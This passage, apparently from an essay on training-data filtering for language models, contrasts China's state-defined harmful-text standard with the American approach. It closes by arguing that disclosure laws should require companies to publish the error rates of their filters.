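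This case is weaker because the people who define harmful text also benefit from removing criticism. Zhuang quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that the Party can't pass the test of governing in the long term if it fails the test of the internet. A filter that serves this aim protects the Party as well as the public. It may also work better than a filter for insults, because filtering in the experiments described earlier was most effective against specific knowledge found in few documents. Knowledge of an event that censors have already removed from most Chinese websites fits that description. A model trained without it might answer questions about the period fluently and give no sign that anything was missing, as the models trained without medical text did.

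American law avoids this danger by keeping the government out of the decision. Defenders of that approach argue that officials can't be trusted to decide which opinions people may encounter. Critics such as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), reply that tolerating hate speech undermines its targets' standing as equal members of society. That argument concerns speech that people see in public, so it applies more directly to a model's output than to its training data. The First Amendment also leaves the choice of training data to a few unelected companies that need not explain their choices in any detail.

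When people dispute whether text is harmful, requiring disclosure is more cautious than imposing a national definition, since raters disagree even within one country and a mistaken definition would affect every model at once. The two disclosure laws would be far more useful if they also required companies to report error rates. China's standard shows that a regulator can ask companies to check 4,000 items by hand. If companies also had to check 4,000 of the items they removed and publish the result, readers could see how much acceptable text each filter discards.
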